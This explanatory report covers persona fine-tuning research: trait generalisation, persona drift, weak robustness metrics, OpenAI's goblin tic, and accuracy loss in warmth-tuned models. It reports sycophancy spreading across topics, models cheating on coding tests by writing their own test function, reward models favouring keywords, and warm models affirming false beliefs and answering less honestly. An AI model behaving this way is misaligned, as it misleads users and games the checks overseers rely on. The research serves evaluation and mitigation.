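A persona can carry over to new topics without carrying over to new kinds of task. To test transfer across topics, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on replies about a single subject that showed one trait, either sycophancy or unsafe advice. They then counted how often the trait appeared in replies about other subjects. Unlike the agreeableness prompts, the training replies were examples of the behaviour itself.

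The two rates followed a simple pattern once Mukherjee and colleagues had converted them with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal curve's cumulative distribution:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

For sycophancy, the rate on the new topic was roughly equal to the rate on the trained topic, so a model that flattered people about legal questions flattered them about as often on finance. Unsafe advice carried over less. In an invented example with α = −1 and β = 0.6, a model that shows a trait in 90% of replies on the trained topic shows it in 41% on the new one. If the rate on the trained topic rises to 98%, the rate on the new one rises to 59%.

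Learning rate, weight decay and length of training mostly moved models along the same line. So if a trait carries over badly, more training on the same topic raises both rates but doesn't close the gap between them. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line on four of the models and used it to predict the fifth, it explained a median of 94% of the variance for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. However, each trait and pair of topics needs its own line, and the tests covered only questions answered in chat.

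Researchers who replicated the open character-training work in 2026 also tested the personas in a different format. They took the released models for ten of the eleven personas (the saboteur was not openly available) and first repeated the chat test, where the original classifiers had an F1 of 0.86 to 0.94, depending on the model. They then ran the same models as agents. Each model received a long system prompt with a list of tools and a task, called tools that returned simulated results, and then sent an email. The classifiers' F1 on the text of those emails fell to between 0.29 and 0.55.

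Some of the character still carried over to the emails. Emails from the untuned models scored about as low as random guessing, while those from models with only the first stage of training scored 0.18 to 0.26. Full training also helped in emails, but much less than in chat.

The fall in F1 is only an indirect measure of the loss of character, because the classifiers were trained on chat replies. An email has a greeting and a sign-off, addresses someone other than the user, and may be shorter. A classifier that relied on how a persona talks to the user would do badly on emails even if the persona were obvious to a human reader.

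A follow-up experiment provides some evidence on this. The researchers removed the agent material from the system prompt and asked the models to draft the email instead of sending it. Most of the gap came from the agent set-up, and a smaller part from the email form. The drafts were emails too, so a general inability to read emails can't easily explain the larger part. But the drafts may have been longer or chattier than the sent emails, or may have come with a remark to the user that gave the persona away.

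A better control would test the classifiers on emails in which the persona is known to be visible. People, or a model from another family, would write emails in each of the ten personas, matched to the agents' emails in length and subject. Blinded readers would then name the persona behind each email, and the team would keep only the emails that most readers got right. If the chat classifiers scored about 0.9 on these, they would work on emails, and the fall in score would be due to the models. If they scored about 0.5, the classifiers could account for most of the fall.

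The same readers should also sort the agents' real emails. With 30 emails per persona, the margin of error on the readers' overall accuracy would be about 6 percentage points. Retraining a classifier on the agents' emails would be cheaper but could mislead in the other direction, because the classifier might detect traces too faint for readers to notice.

It's also debatable whether the persona should show in an email at all. Someone who has a sarcastic assistant write to their landlord probably doesn't want a sarcastic email. A fairer test of an agent would look at its decisions, such as whether a protective assistant asks before deleting files. The replication used emails partly because such tests would probably need a specialised judge and a separate scenario for each persona.

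### Long conversations

Most persona tests use one or two replies. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Each system prompt assigned one of eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 or Michael Scott from *The Office*. In half the conversations the user interviewed the character about itself, and in the rest the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan.

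To see how the character changed, the researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from before the first message to the end, and asked the same test questions at each point. This takes much less computation than holding a new long conversation for every question. A judge model also rated the replies within the conversations for style, staying in character and knowledge of the character's background. One of the researchers rated 250 items by hand and agreed with the judge fairly well (Cohen's kappa was 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

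All three ratings fell as the conversations went on, and they fell further when the user wanted help with tasks. A full context window doesn't explain the drop, since even the longest conversation filled only about three quarters of it. The ratings of larger models fell less, but the drop was still significant.

The models drifted back toward their default behaviour. Their questionnaire answers moved away from the character's known traits and closer to the answers the same model gave without a persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also searched for sets of words that distinguished persona replies from default ones, and found 41% fewer after the full conversation than at the start. As the personas faded, refusals of harmful requests rose toward the default level. A team that tracked only the refusal rate would have seen an improvement and might not have noticed that the persona was disappearing.

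Luz de Araujo and colleagues note that their conversations are longer than 99.99% of those in a large public collection, so for most products the first ten or twenty rounds matter more than the hundredth. Their personas also came from prompts. A tuned persona might last longer, because it doesn't depend on an instruction that gets further away with each round, but the character-training tests above stopped at the second reply. Developers can use the same method, unchanged, on a tuned model. They should include task-based conversations, since in the agent experiment, too, character was weakest when the model had work to do.

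### How a robustness score can reward having no persona

Pressure, new formats and long conversations all invite a before-and-after comparison, and a model with no persona does very well on those because it has nothing to lose. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, provide a clear numerical case. They wanted models to solve maths problems equally well whether the system prompt calls them a mathematician or a kindergartener. Their stability score divides accuracy under the worst persona by accuracy under the best:

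$$\text{stability} = \frac{\min_p \text{accuracy}(p)}{\max_p \text{accuracy}(p)}$$

A model that ignores persona prompts scores 1. Oh and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways on school maths problems, then tested it on harder problems under 16 personas. They separately measured how well it could play a persona, using the persona-consistency task from PersonaGym, a role-playing benchmark scored out of 5.

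| Training | Accuracy, worst persona | Accuracy, best persona | Stability | Persona consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions | 30.3% | 37.2% | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 34.0% | 49.6% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| The same, with varied personas in the prompts | 41.0% | 48.6% | 0.818 | 3.41 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised stability a great deal but made the model worse on almost every other measure. Accuracy under the worst persona hardly improved, and most of the gain in stability came from a fall in accuracy under the best one. If the best accuracy had stayed at its original 46.0%, the worst persona's 30.3% would have given a stability of only 0.66. Average accuracy dropped from 42.5% to 34.6%, and the model became much worse at staying in character, so the higher stability score did not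 mean that the persona was more robust.

Oh and colleagues avoided that mistake by designing the score for maths accuracy and reporting persona consistency beside it. Their last row also shows that the two can improve together, since training on prompts with many different personas and rewarding only the answer made the model both more stable and better at playing a role. Fine-tuning on solutions rewritten in each persona's voice produced a different trade-off, in which consistency was 3.31 but stability fell to 0.591.

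A tuned persona can also appear robust under pressure when it was weak to begin with. If readers recognise the intended persona in 12% of a model's replies both before and after pressure, retention is 100%, even though the model showed little of the persona at either point. A robustness result therefore needs to include the persona's strength without pressure and the untuned model's score on the same test. A retention figure is worth reporting only when the gap between those two is large.

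### Training directly on persona consistency

Some researchers have turned persona checks into training rewards. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play a student, a therapy patient and a partner in casual conversation. Developers use such simulations to train and test tutoring or counselling systems. Untuned models play these roles badly. For example, a simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a few kind words.

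The reward was what Abdulhai and colleagues call prompt-to-line consistency:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

Here P is the description of the persona, r_t is the model's line at turn t, and T is the number of lines. J is 1 if a judge, Llama 3.1 70B, finds that the line fits the description and 0 if it finds a contradiction. The judge gets each line without the rest of the conversation.

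| Role | Untuned | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 |

The test conversations were new, but they reused existing persona descriptions and were scored with the same metric that supplied the reward. As with the Austen model, part of the gain for the student and the patient may come from a better fit to the judge.

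The conversation partner differs because supervised fine-tuning had already reached 0.980 before any reinforcement learning. Over-optimisation of the reward can't explain that gain, but blandness might, since a speaker who gives few specifics has few chances to contradict a description. The fine-tuning data included conversations by Mistral 7B, which scored 0.955 in this role without tuning. Abdulhai and colleagues observed that Mistral's dialogue was much less varied than Llama's.

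The metric has this weakness because a line that reveals nothing about the persona passes. In one of the sample conversations, the description calls for a student who learns by proposing realistic case studies. The student makes general remarks about Napoleon's charisma and downfall and never proposes a case, but still scores 1.0. Some of the judge's explanations for that conversation describe the line being judged as contradicting the student's background, yet the final score counts no contradictions.

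In another sample with a perfect score, a social-work student from a Puerto Rican family in Chicago repeatedly tells a chef that she cares about bridging cultural gaps through food. Restating the profile is a safe way to pass, and a model could easily learn the habit in training. Neither sample is identified as coming from a tuned model, so they are evidence of what the metric permits but not of what the tuning produced.

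The metric can also penalise good acting, as Abdulhai and colleagues recognise. People change their minds, and a patient who slowly improves over several sessions is more realistic than one who never does. The researchers also measured whether each line agrees with the speaker's earlier lines. For two models, this agreement rose in longer conversations while agreement with the persona fell. They suggest that lines which have drifted from the persona tend to agree with one another, which means a model that has reverted to being a generic assistant could still score well on this second measure.

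The evidence from measures other than the reward is limited. The judge agreed with human raters on prompt-to-line consistency in a respectable 75% to 90% of cases, depending on the role. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings supported the improvement after tuning, but they don't give separate scores for the tuned models. GPT-4o-mini rated ten conversations per role and gave the tuned patient 65% for persona quality and 40% for adaptivity. Without ratings of the untuned patient, we can't tell whether tuning raised or lowered those scores.

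A stronger version of the metric would also show a judge the whole conversation and several similar persona descriptions, and ask which description matches the speaker. A speaker who reveals nothing would fail. A speaker could still pass by restating the profile, so the team would also have to count repeated phrases and keep at least one of these measures out of the reward.

*PersonaArena* (2026) comes closer to a proper test. Its developers tuned Qwen3-8B on their own simulated role-play, then evaluated it on PersonaGym, which other researchers had designed. Preference optimisation raised the overall score from 3.66 to 4.09, close to GPT-4.1's 4.28, while supervised fine-tuning reached 3.88. The preference-tuned model also improved its scores for persona consistency (3.75 to 4.25) and linguistic habits (3.13 to 3.75). Although the tasks and grading were new, the characters still came from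 PersonaArena and may have appeared in the tuning data.

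## Checking whether the style spreads to places where nobody asked for it

A tuned style can spread to places where users don't want it. A model tuned to joke in one mode may start joking in legal summaries or commit messages, and testing only the intended mode will not reveal this. The best-documented case is ChatGPT's tendency to mention goblins.

### How goblins got into ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit of using metaphors about creatures to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. The Nerdy system prompt described an unapologetically nerdy mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. During reinforcement learning, one reward signal scored how well replies fitted this personality, but it also favoured these metaphors, which nobody intended.

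The first signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still rare, so nobody was alarmed.

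GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and this time OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio of mentions per response is

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

An average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblins as an average response elsewhere.

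That ratio could have causes other than training, since the prompt asks for playful language and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more often. The growth over time is better evidence that training was responsible. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports figures from OpenAI's chart showing that goblin mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881%, or about fortyfold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The prompt and its users would have had to change a great deal to explain that. Mentions also rose by 737% under the Quirky personality and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. PC Gamer gives a rise of 64% for the default personality, but news outlets disagree about that figure.

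### Auditing a reward with paired outputs

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to examine replies the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared how the reward signals had scored replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and replies that didn't. Comparing replies to the same task matters because replies about a fantasy novel, for example, are more likely to mention goblins and might also score higher for other reasons. The Nerdy reward stood out because it scored the creature replies higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

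This figure is the share of datasets with a positive difference. OpenAI doesn't report the size of the difference, which, by the exponential-tilt calculation, determines how common a rewarded word becomes. It also doesn't report the number of datasets. If there were 21, for example, 16 positive results would make 76.2%, and chance alone would produce at least that many about once in 75 audits, which isn't very rare for a search that covers many reward signals.

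The paired replies also differed in more than one word. Playful replies are more likely to mention goblins, and the reward was supposed to favour playful replies, so replies with "goblin" would have tended to score higher even if the word itself had no effect on the score. A stricter audit would replace "goblin" with an equally playful word and score the reply again.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested a reward model suspected of favouring replies that mention "AI". For each of 1,000 prompts that hadn't been used to train the reward model, GPT-4.1-mini wrote two replies meant to match in helpfulness, safety and length, but only one used the keyword frequently. The reward model gave the keyword versions an average score of 5.84 and the others 5.23, and preferred the keyword version in 76.9% of pairs. Four outside reward models more often preferred the version without it, which suggests that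 the keyword wasn't improving the replies. Three reward models built with methods meant to make them robust also favoured the keyword, one of them in 96.8% of pairs, so models built with such methods still need to be audited.

Both audits began with a suspected word. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the search for candidates by generating explanations of why a reward model preferred one reply to another. It found six potential ways to hack the reward from 50 pairs of replies, after counterfactual filtering. Developers could then test each one with edited pairs.

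A biased reward explains why mentions of goblins became more common under the Nerdy prompt, but not why they appeared without it. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. In an invented example, mentions rise from 0.1% to 4% of replies with the prompt and from 0.001% to 0.04% without it. Both rates rise fortyfold, but Nerdy replies are still 100 times as likely to mention goblins, so a habit can spread to every context and remain heavily concentrated in one. Training would produce this pattern if it raised the word's log-odds by the same amount in every context, because that multiplies all small probabilities by about the same factor.

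PC Gamer's figures don't fit this pattern well, since the figure for Friendly rose less than fourfold while the one for Nerdy rose fortyfold. But they compare two releases that differ in much more than one reward signal.

### The loop through reused outputs

OpenAI describes a second way a tic can spread. Developers often reuse replies from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Once the reward has made goblins more common, some of those examples mention goblins, and a model fine-tuned on them becomes more likely to mention them too. Its replies may then become examples for the next round, so the tic can keep growing even if no later reward favours it. If developers store the examples without the original system prompt, the model also learns the habit as part of ordinary conversation.

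OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The company doesn't estimate how much of the spread came from reused data. Mentions were already rising in responses without the Nerdy prompt while the model was being rewarded for the personality, so the reused data was probably not the only cause.

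OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy mode but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, which is strong evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt.

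As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention the creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints the full instruction. PC Gamer fairly called it a band-aid, because an instruction doesn't change the model's weights. The other two repairs address the cause, but OpenAI's account gives no results for a model trained after they were made.

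Filtering by word also has limits. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) banned the characters through which a hidden preference showed in a model's output, and in 102 of 192 cases the preference showed up in another way.

### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Some habits spread much further than others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on a chatbot's default persona, the helpful assistant it acts as without special instructions. They propose that this persona influences replies under every system prompt, while a persona evoked by one prompt affects only replies under that prompt. On this account, if a training prompt evokes a persona close to the default, training changes the shared persona and the habit spreads. If the persona is distant from the default, training mostly changes that local persona and the habit stays there.

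To test this, they taught two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, four habits: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, confirming a user's wrong answers and cheating on coding tests. They taught each habit separately under 15 system prompts, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models, and tested every model under the other prompts too. They define the narrowness of a habit as

$$\Delta = B(s_{\text{train}}) - \text{average of } B(s) \text{ over the other prompts}$$

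where B(s) is how often the habit appears under prompt s. Prompts that explicitly ask for the habit don't count toward the average. A narrowness of 60 percentage points means that the habit is mostly confined to its training prompt. A value near zero means that it appears about equally often everywhere.

Zhao and colleagues also measured each prompt's distance from the default persona before any fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt, averaged its internal activations at the last token, and took the cosine distance between that average and the one under the default prompt. Distance correlated positively with narrowness, with an average correlation across the four habits of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

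Correlations of that size leave roughly half the variance unexplained for Qwen and about two thirds for Llama. Distance is useful for ranking prompts by how likely a habit is to leak from them, but Zhao and colleagues caution that it can't predict how far a given habit will spread.

Earlier training makes a large difference. In another experiment, they first taught the models a habit with no system prompt, then trained them again under a persona prompt. The table shows how often the models mentioned goblins when both stages taught them to, averaged over three persona prompts.

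| Goblin training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then under the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When a model was trained only under a persona prompt, the goblins appeared almost entirely under that prompt. When the model had already been trained without a prompt, the same training raised the goblin rate elsewhere from 46.4% to 68.0%. The earlier training can have an effect even when it teaches a different habit. For example, goblin training reduced the narrowness of later sycophancy training from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

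### Whether the theory accounts for the goblins

One of the 15 prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins under it, the narrowness was 61.9 points. So the theory seems to predict that a reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt would not have affected ChatGPT under other prompts.

Training history may explain the conflict. Mentions of goblins had become more common across ChatGPT by GPT-5.1, and training on reused outputs could have taught later models to mention them under ordinary prompts. Further Nerdy training would then resemble the last row of the table. The comparison is loose, though, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately trained their model to mention goblins in the first stage, after which goblins appeared in almost half of all replies.

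Distance from the default persona explains less. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to respond to web text under the playful prompt just as it would with no prompt, which reduced the prompt's distance from the default persona from 0.0221 to 0.0014. Sycophancy taught afterwards under the playful prompt spread much more widely than before, with narrowness falling from 26.0 to 5.6 points. For goblins, narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, so bringing the two personas close together was not enough to make the word spread widely.

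There may also be less to explain than it seems, because ChatGPT's goblins were fairly narrow by the standard of these experiments. Narrowness is measured as a difference in percentage points, so a habit that appears in 0.4% of replies elsewhere counts as confined. In the table, goblins were about 160 times as common under the persona prompt as elsewhere, and in ChatGPT they were about 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere. ChatGPT has so many users that even a slight spread is conspicuous. The most plausible reading is that the Nerdy prompt confined most of the habit, some of it spread, and reused outputs made it spread further. This remains a guess, because Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on examples that all mentioned goblins, whereas OpenAI's models learned from a reward.

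### Keeping the default persona in place

If habits spread through the default persona, developers can try to hold that persona still while they train a different one. Zhao and colleagues do this with a method they call persona-preserving regularisation, which adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\right]$$

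Here π is the policy, π_ref the reference model, x a user's message and s₀ the default prompt. This penalty limits drift under the default prompt, where developers don't want the model to change, whereas an ordinary KL penalty limits drift under the training prompt, where they want it to change.

They tested it on goblin training under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt from which habits spread easily.

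| Model | Penalty | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The penalty removed most of the spread without weakening the habit where the researchers wanted it. Mixing the original model's default replies into the training data was simpler and worked about as well. Cheating on coding tests was harder to contain in Llama, where it still appeared in 24.5% of answers under other prompts, down from 87.1%.

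They also tested a version of the penalty in reinforcement learning, using coding problems and a grader that the model could fool by supplying its own test function. Without a penalty, the model cheated in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the prompt. With the new penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2%. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but the model learned less. Under the training prompt, accuracy rose from 38.0% before training to 40.7% with the ordinary penalty and 44.2% with the new one. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the advantage over the ordinary penalty is less certain than the drop in cheating.

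The cheating disappeared even under the training prompt, where the penalty didn't directly apply. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the penalty made the model less likely to discover the exploit at all. In style tuning, the same effect could suppress a tic before the reward reinforced it, but it might suppress the intended style too. The researchers didn't test a style reward, so a team that tries this method needs to check that the persona still develops.

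The method also assumes that the default persona should stay as it is. A company that wants its ordinary assistant to be warmer can't use the default prompt as the fixed point. It might instead use prompts for modes that should stay the same, such as a coding-agent mode, although the published tests don't cover that.

Another way to limit spread is to train only part of the model. Mukherjee and colleagues restricted fine-tuning to three consecutive layers and measured how steeply a trait's rate on a new topic rose with its rate on the trained topic. For models trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on DIY questions, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. So once models had learned the behaviour well, those trained on the late layers gave less unsafe advice on other topics than those trained on the early layers with the same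 rate on the trained topic. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference. A verbal tic might behave like either trait, so restricting the layers is worth trying only with a test for spread in place.

### A grid of contexts and a search for new words

Zhao and colleagues' experimental design also works as a routine test. Each row of the grid is a model, starting with the untuned one, and each column is a context in which developers test it. The invented example below shows how often replies contain a tic that came with a dry-humour persona.

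| Model | Dry-humour prompt | No system prompt | Professional prompt | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Tuned under the dry-humour prompt | 30% | 3% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Tuned with no system prompt | 24% | 22% | 15% | 6% |

The tic spreads less here when the model is tuned under the persona prompt, but it still becomes 15 times as common in ordinary replies, so developers should look at both the difference and the ratio between the tuned and untuned models' rates. The target style can also spread, so they can fill in a second grid with a held-out score for it.

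Most teams train under one or two prompts, so they need only a few rows, and adding columns for more test prompts takes little work. Useful ones include a generic assistant prompt, a very different persona and a prompt that forbids the habit. Zhao and colleagues used a noir detective, a Python programmer and a version of OpenAI's rule against creatures. They point out that context can also come from earlier turns or an attached document, so some tests should provide it that way, without a system prompt.

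Detecting a rare tic takes a large sample. If a word appears in none of 300 replies, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, and it takes about 3,000 replies without the word to lower that limit to 0.1%.

The grid measures only habits that somebody has thought to count, and OpenAI checked for goblins because one researcher happened to notice them. Developers therefore also need an open-ended search. They can run the script for counting repeated phrases across replies on single words, separately for every column, and rank the words by ratio as well as by difference. A ranking by difference alone would probably miss a word as rare as "goblin".

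In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend finding candidate words in one sample and testing them in another. Testing 20,000 words at a 1% significance threshold would flag about 200 by chance. They also advise correcting for length, because longer replies give every word more chances to appear.

A word that passes the second test may still be harmless. Wu and colleagues define a tic as a recurring expression with little connection to what the reply needs. They propose recording both the share of replies that contain a word and the share in which a reader finds at least one use unnecessary or inappropriate. By the latter measure, most of ChatGPT's uses of the word "frog" would have been acceptable.

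Word counts can miss changes in layout or manner. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of a model the same 1,000 user prompts, had another language model describe the differences between the replies, and grouped the descriptions into hypotheses. They then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. Between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method found an increase in tables, and a direct count confirmed a rise from 0.7% to 13.9% of replies. But it failed to detect that another model had been trained to assume its users were women, because the prompts rarely elicited that assumption.

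A team with access to the model's next-token scores can look for changes that its replies may not show. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs the original and tuned models over the same ordinary web text and lists the tokens that tuning has made more likely at each position. The tokens that appear most often in these lists show what the model has learned, even if it rarely writes them. For instance, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking may favour "cake" in unrelated text. On a model with 52 planted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of them, so the method usefully supplements reading replies but can't replace it.

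If a new word has become more common only under the persona prompt, developers can decide whether it belongs to the style. If it has also become more common with no system prompt, they should run the paired audit on every reward signal and search their stored outputs for the word before fine-tuning another model on them. OpenAI, for example, found out why its models were mentioning goblins more often only after GPT-5.5 had started training.

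## Checking accuracy, honesty and other traits that were not meant to change

A model can become less accurate or less honest even as its style improves and appears only where users want it. Counting unusual words exposed ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, but it won't reveal this problem, because a wrong answer can use ordinary language. Developers have to test accuracy and honesty directly, before and after tuning. The Oxford warmth study shows how much they can miss if they don't.

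### How much accuracy the warm models lost

Ibrahim and colleagues tested their five models before and after the warmth tuning on 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), and on 125 questions about conspiracy theories. The models gave free-text answers, which GPT-4o compared with the known correct ones.

Before tuning, the models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. After tuning, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase of 7.43 points comes from a regression that allows for differences between models and tests.

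The researchers also added remarks that a real user might make. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When the user expressed admiration for the model, it shrank to about 5. When the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding "I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina, a warm Mistral model replied that many people believe he did, and cited declassified documents in support.

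The abstract of the 2025 preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues gives a rise in error rates of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.43. The appendix explains the difference. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the four tests.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Wrong belief | Sad user with wrong belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
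| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

The appendix covers 18 kinds of prompt for each model. Accuracy fell by at least 10 points in about a third of the combinations of model and prompt, mostly with Mistral or Qwen. The abstract's range therefore describes the worst third of the results, while 7.43 points is the average loss on plain questions. The average for sad users also doesn't reflect every model, because GPT-4o and Mistral lost less accuracy with a sad user than on plain questions.

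The version published in *Nature* in April 2026 keeps both the range and the 7.43-point average, but its title is more cautious, with "can reduce accuracy" in place of the preprint's "makes them less reliable". In the university's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write that warm chatbots are "up to 30% less accurate", which turns percentage points into per cent. In Qwen's worst case, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 49.3%, a drop of 27.5 percentage points but a relative fall of 36%, and the number of errors more than doubled. Reporting both accuracy rates avoids the confusion.

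### Why standard benchmarks missed the loss

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran two standard benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems). Most scores barely changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. But the changes on MMLU did not match the losses on the plain questions in the table. Llama 8B had lost almost nothing on those questions, while Mistral lost 15 points on them even though it scored 70.5% on MMLU both before and after tuning.

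The format probably explains part of this. Multiple-choice answers are letters and maths answers are numbers, so a change in conversational manner has little chance to affect them. The tests also don't include users who express sadness or mistaken beliefs. These differences can't be the whole explanation, because most of the warm models also did worse on plain questions. The researchers say they don't yet know which features of a task cause the loss.

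Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, so weaker safety training doesn't explain the errors. The warm models' shorter replies don't explain them either, since adjusting for length only reduces the average accuracy loss from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The study excluded refusals from three of the four accuracy tests, which slightly complicates the comparison. On the medical questions, the original Llama 70B refused 633 of 14,000 prompts and the warm version only 50. Some of the warm model's extra errors may come from questions that the original didn't attempt, though this could account for at most about 4 points on that test.

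To test whether any fine-tuning would do the same damage, the researchers tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Asking for warmth in a system prompt instead of tuning produced smaller, less consistent losses.

### A trade-off or a fault in the score

Human raters confirmed that the models had become warmer, so a better warmth score would not have prevented these errors. The fine-tuning could have caused them regardless of its style. The warm examples could have taught the models to agree with people as well as to be kind. Or warmth and accuracy could conflict, so that any training method that made a model this warm would also make it less accurate by a similar amount.

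Shi and colleagues have the best evidence that fine-tuning itself damages models. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. A DeepSeek model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 82% to 55% after training on the original replies and to 59% after training on the warm ones, so warmth can't be the main cause of the loss.

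But their experiment is less informative about the Oxford result. They used about ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate, so their models had more opportunity to forget. They tested medical knowledge and misconceptions with multiple-choice questions, a format that may have hidden the loss at Oxford. Their sycophancy test could show little added harm, because the untuned models already sided with the user at least 93% of the time.

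The Oxford control has a weakness too, because a cold style isn't neutral. Cold tuning raised Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions by 7 points, so a direct style may suit factual tests well enough to hide damage from the tuning. Neither group trained models on all three kinds of reply (original, cold and warm). An experiment to check for hidden damage would train the same models on each kind, with the same settings and several runs of each, and test them all on open questions.

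Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that constant warmth itself does some harm. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled their tests, and wrote two versions of the replies. One was warm throughout, while the other was warm only for emotional support and firm, direct or professional elsewhere. The table shows scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

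| Model | Untuned | Warm throughout | Tone varied by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The constantly warm version was the least honest for all three models, although maths and general knowledge scores fell by no more than 4 points. With only 125 questions, the smaller differences are uncertain. These models may also have kept more of their accuracy because they gained less warmth. On a test of counselling replies scored out of 5, the warm Llama model gained only 0.14 points, compared with 0.81 after training on the larger warm set. A fair comparison of errors requires models matched for warmth.

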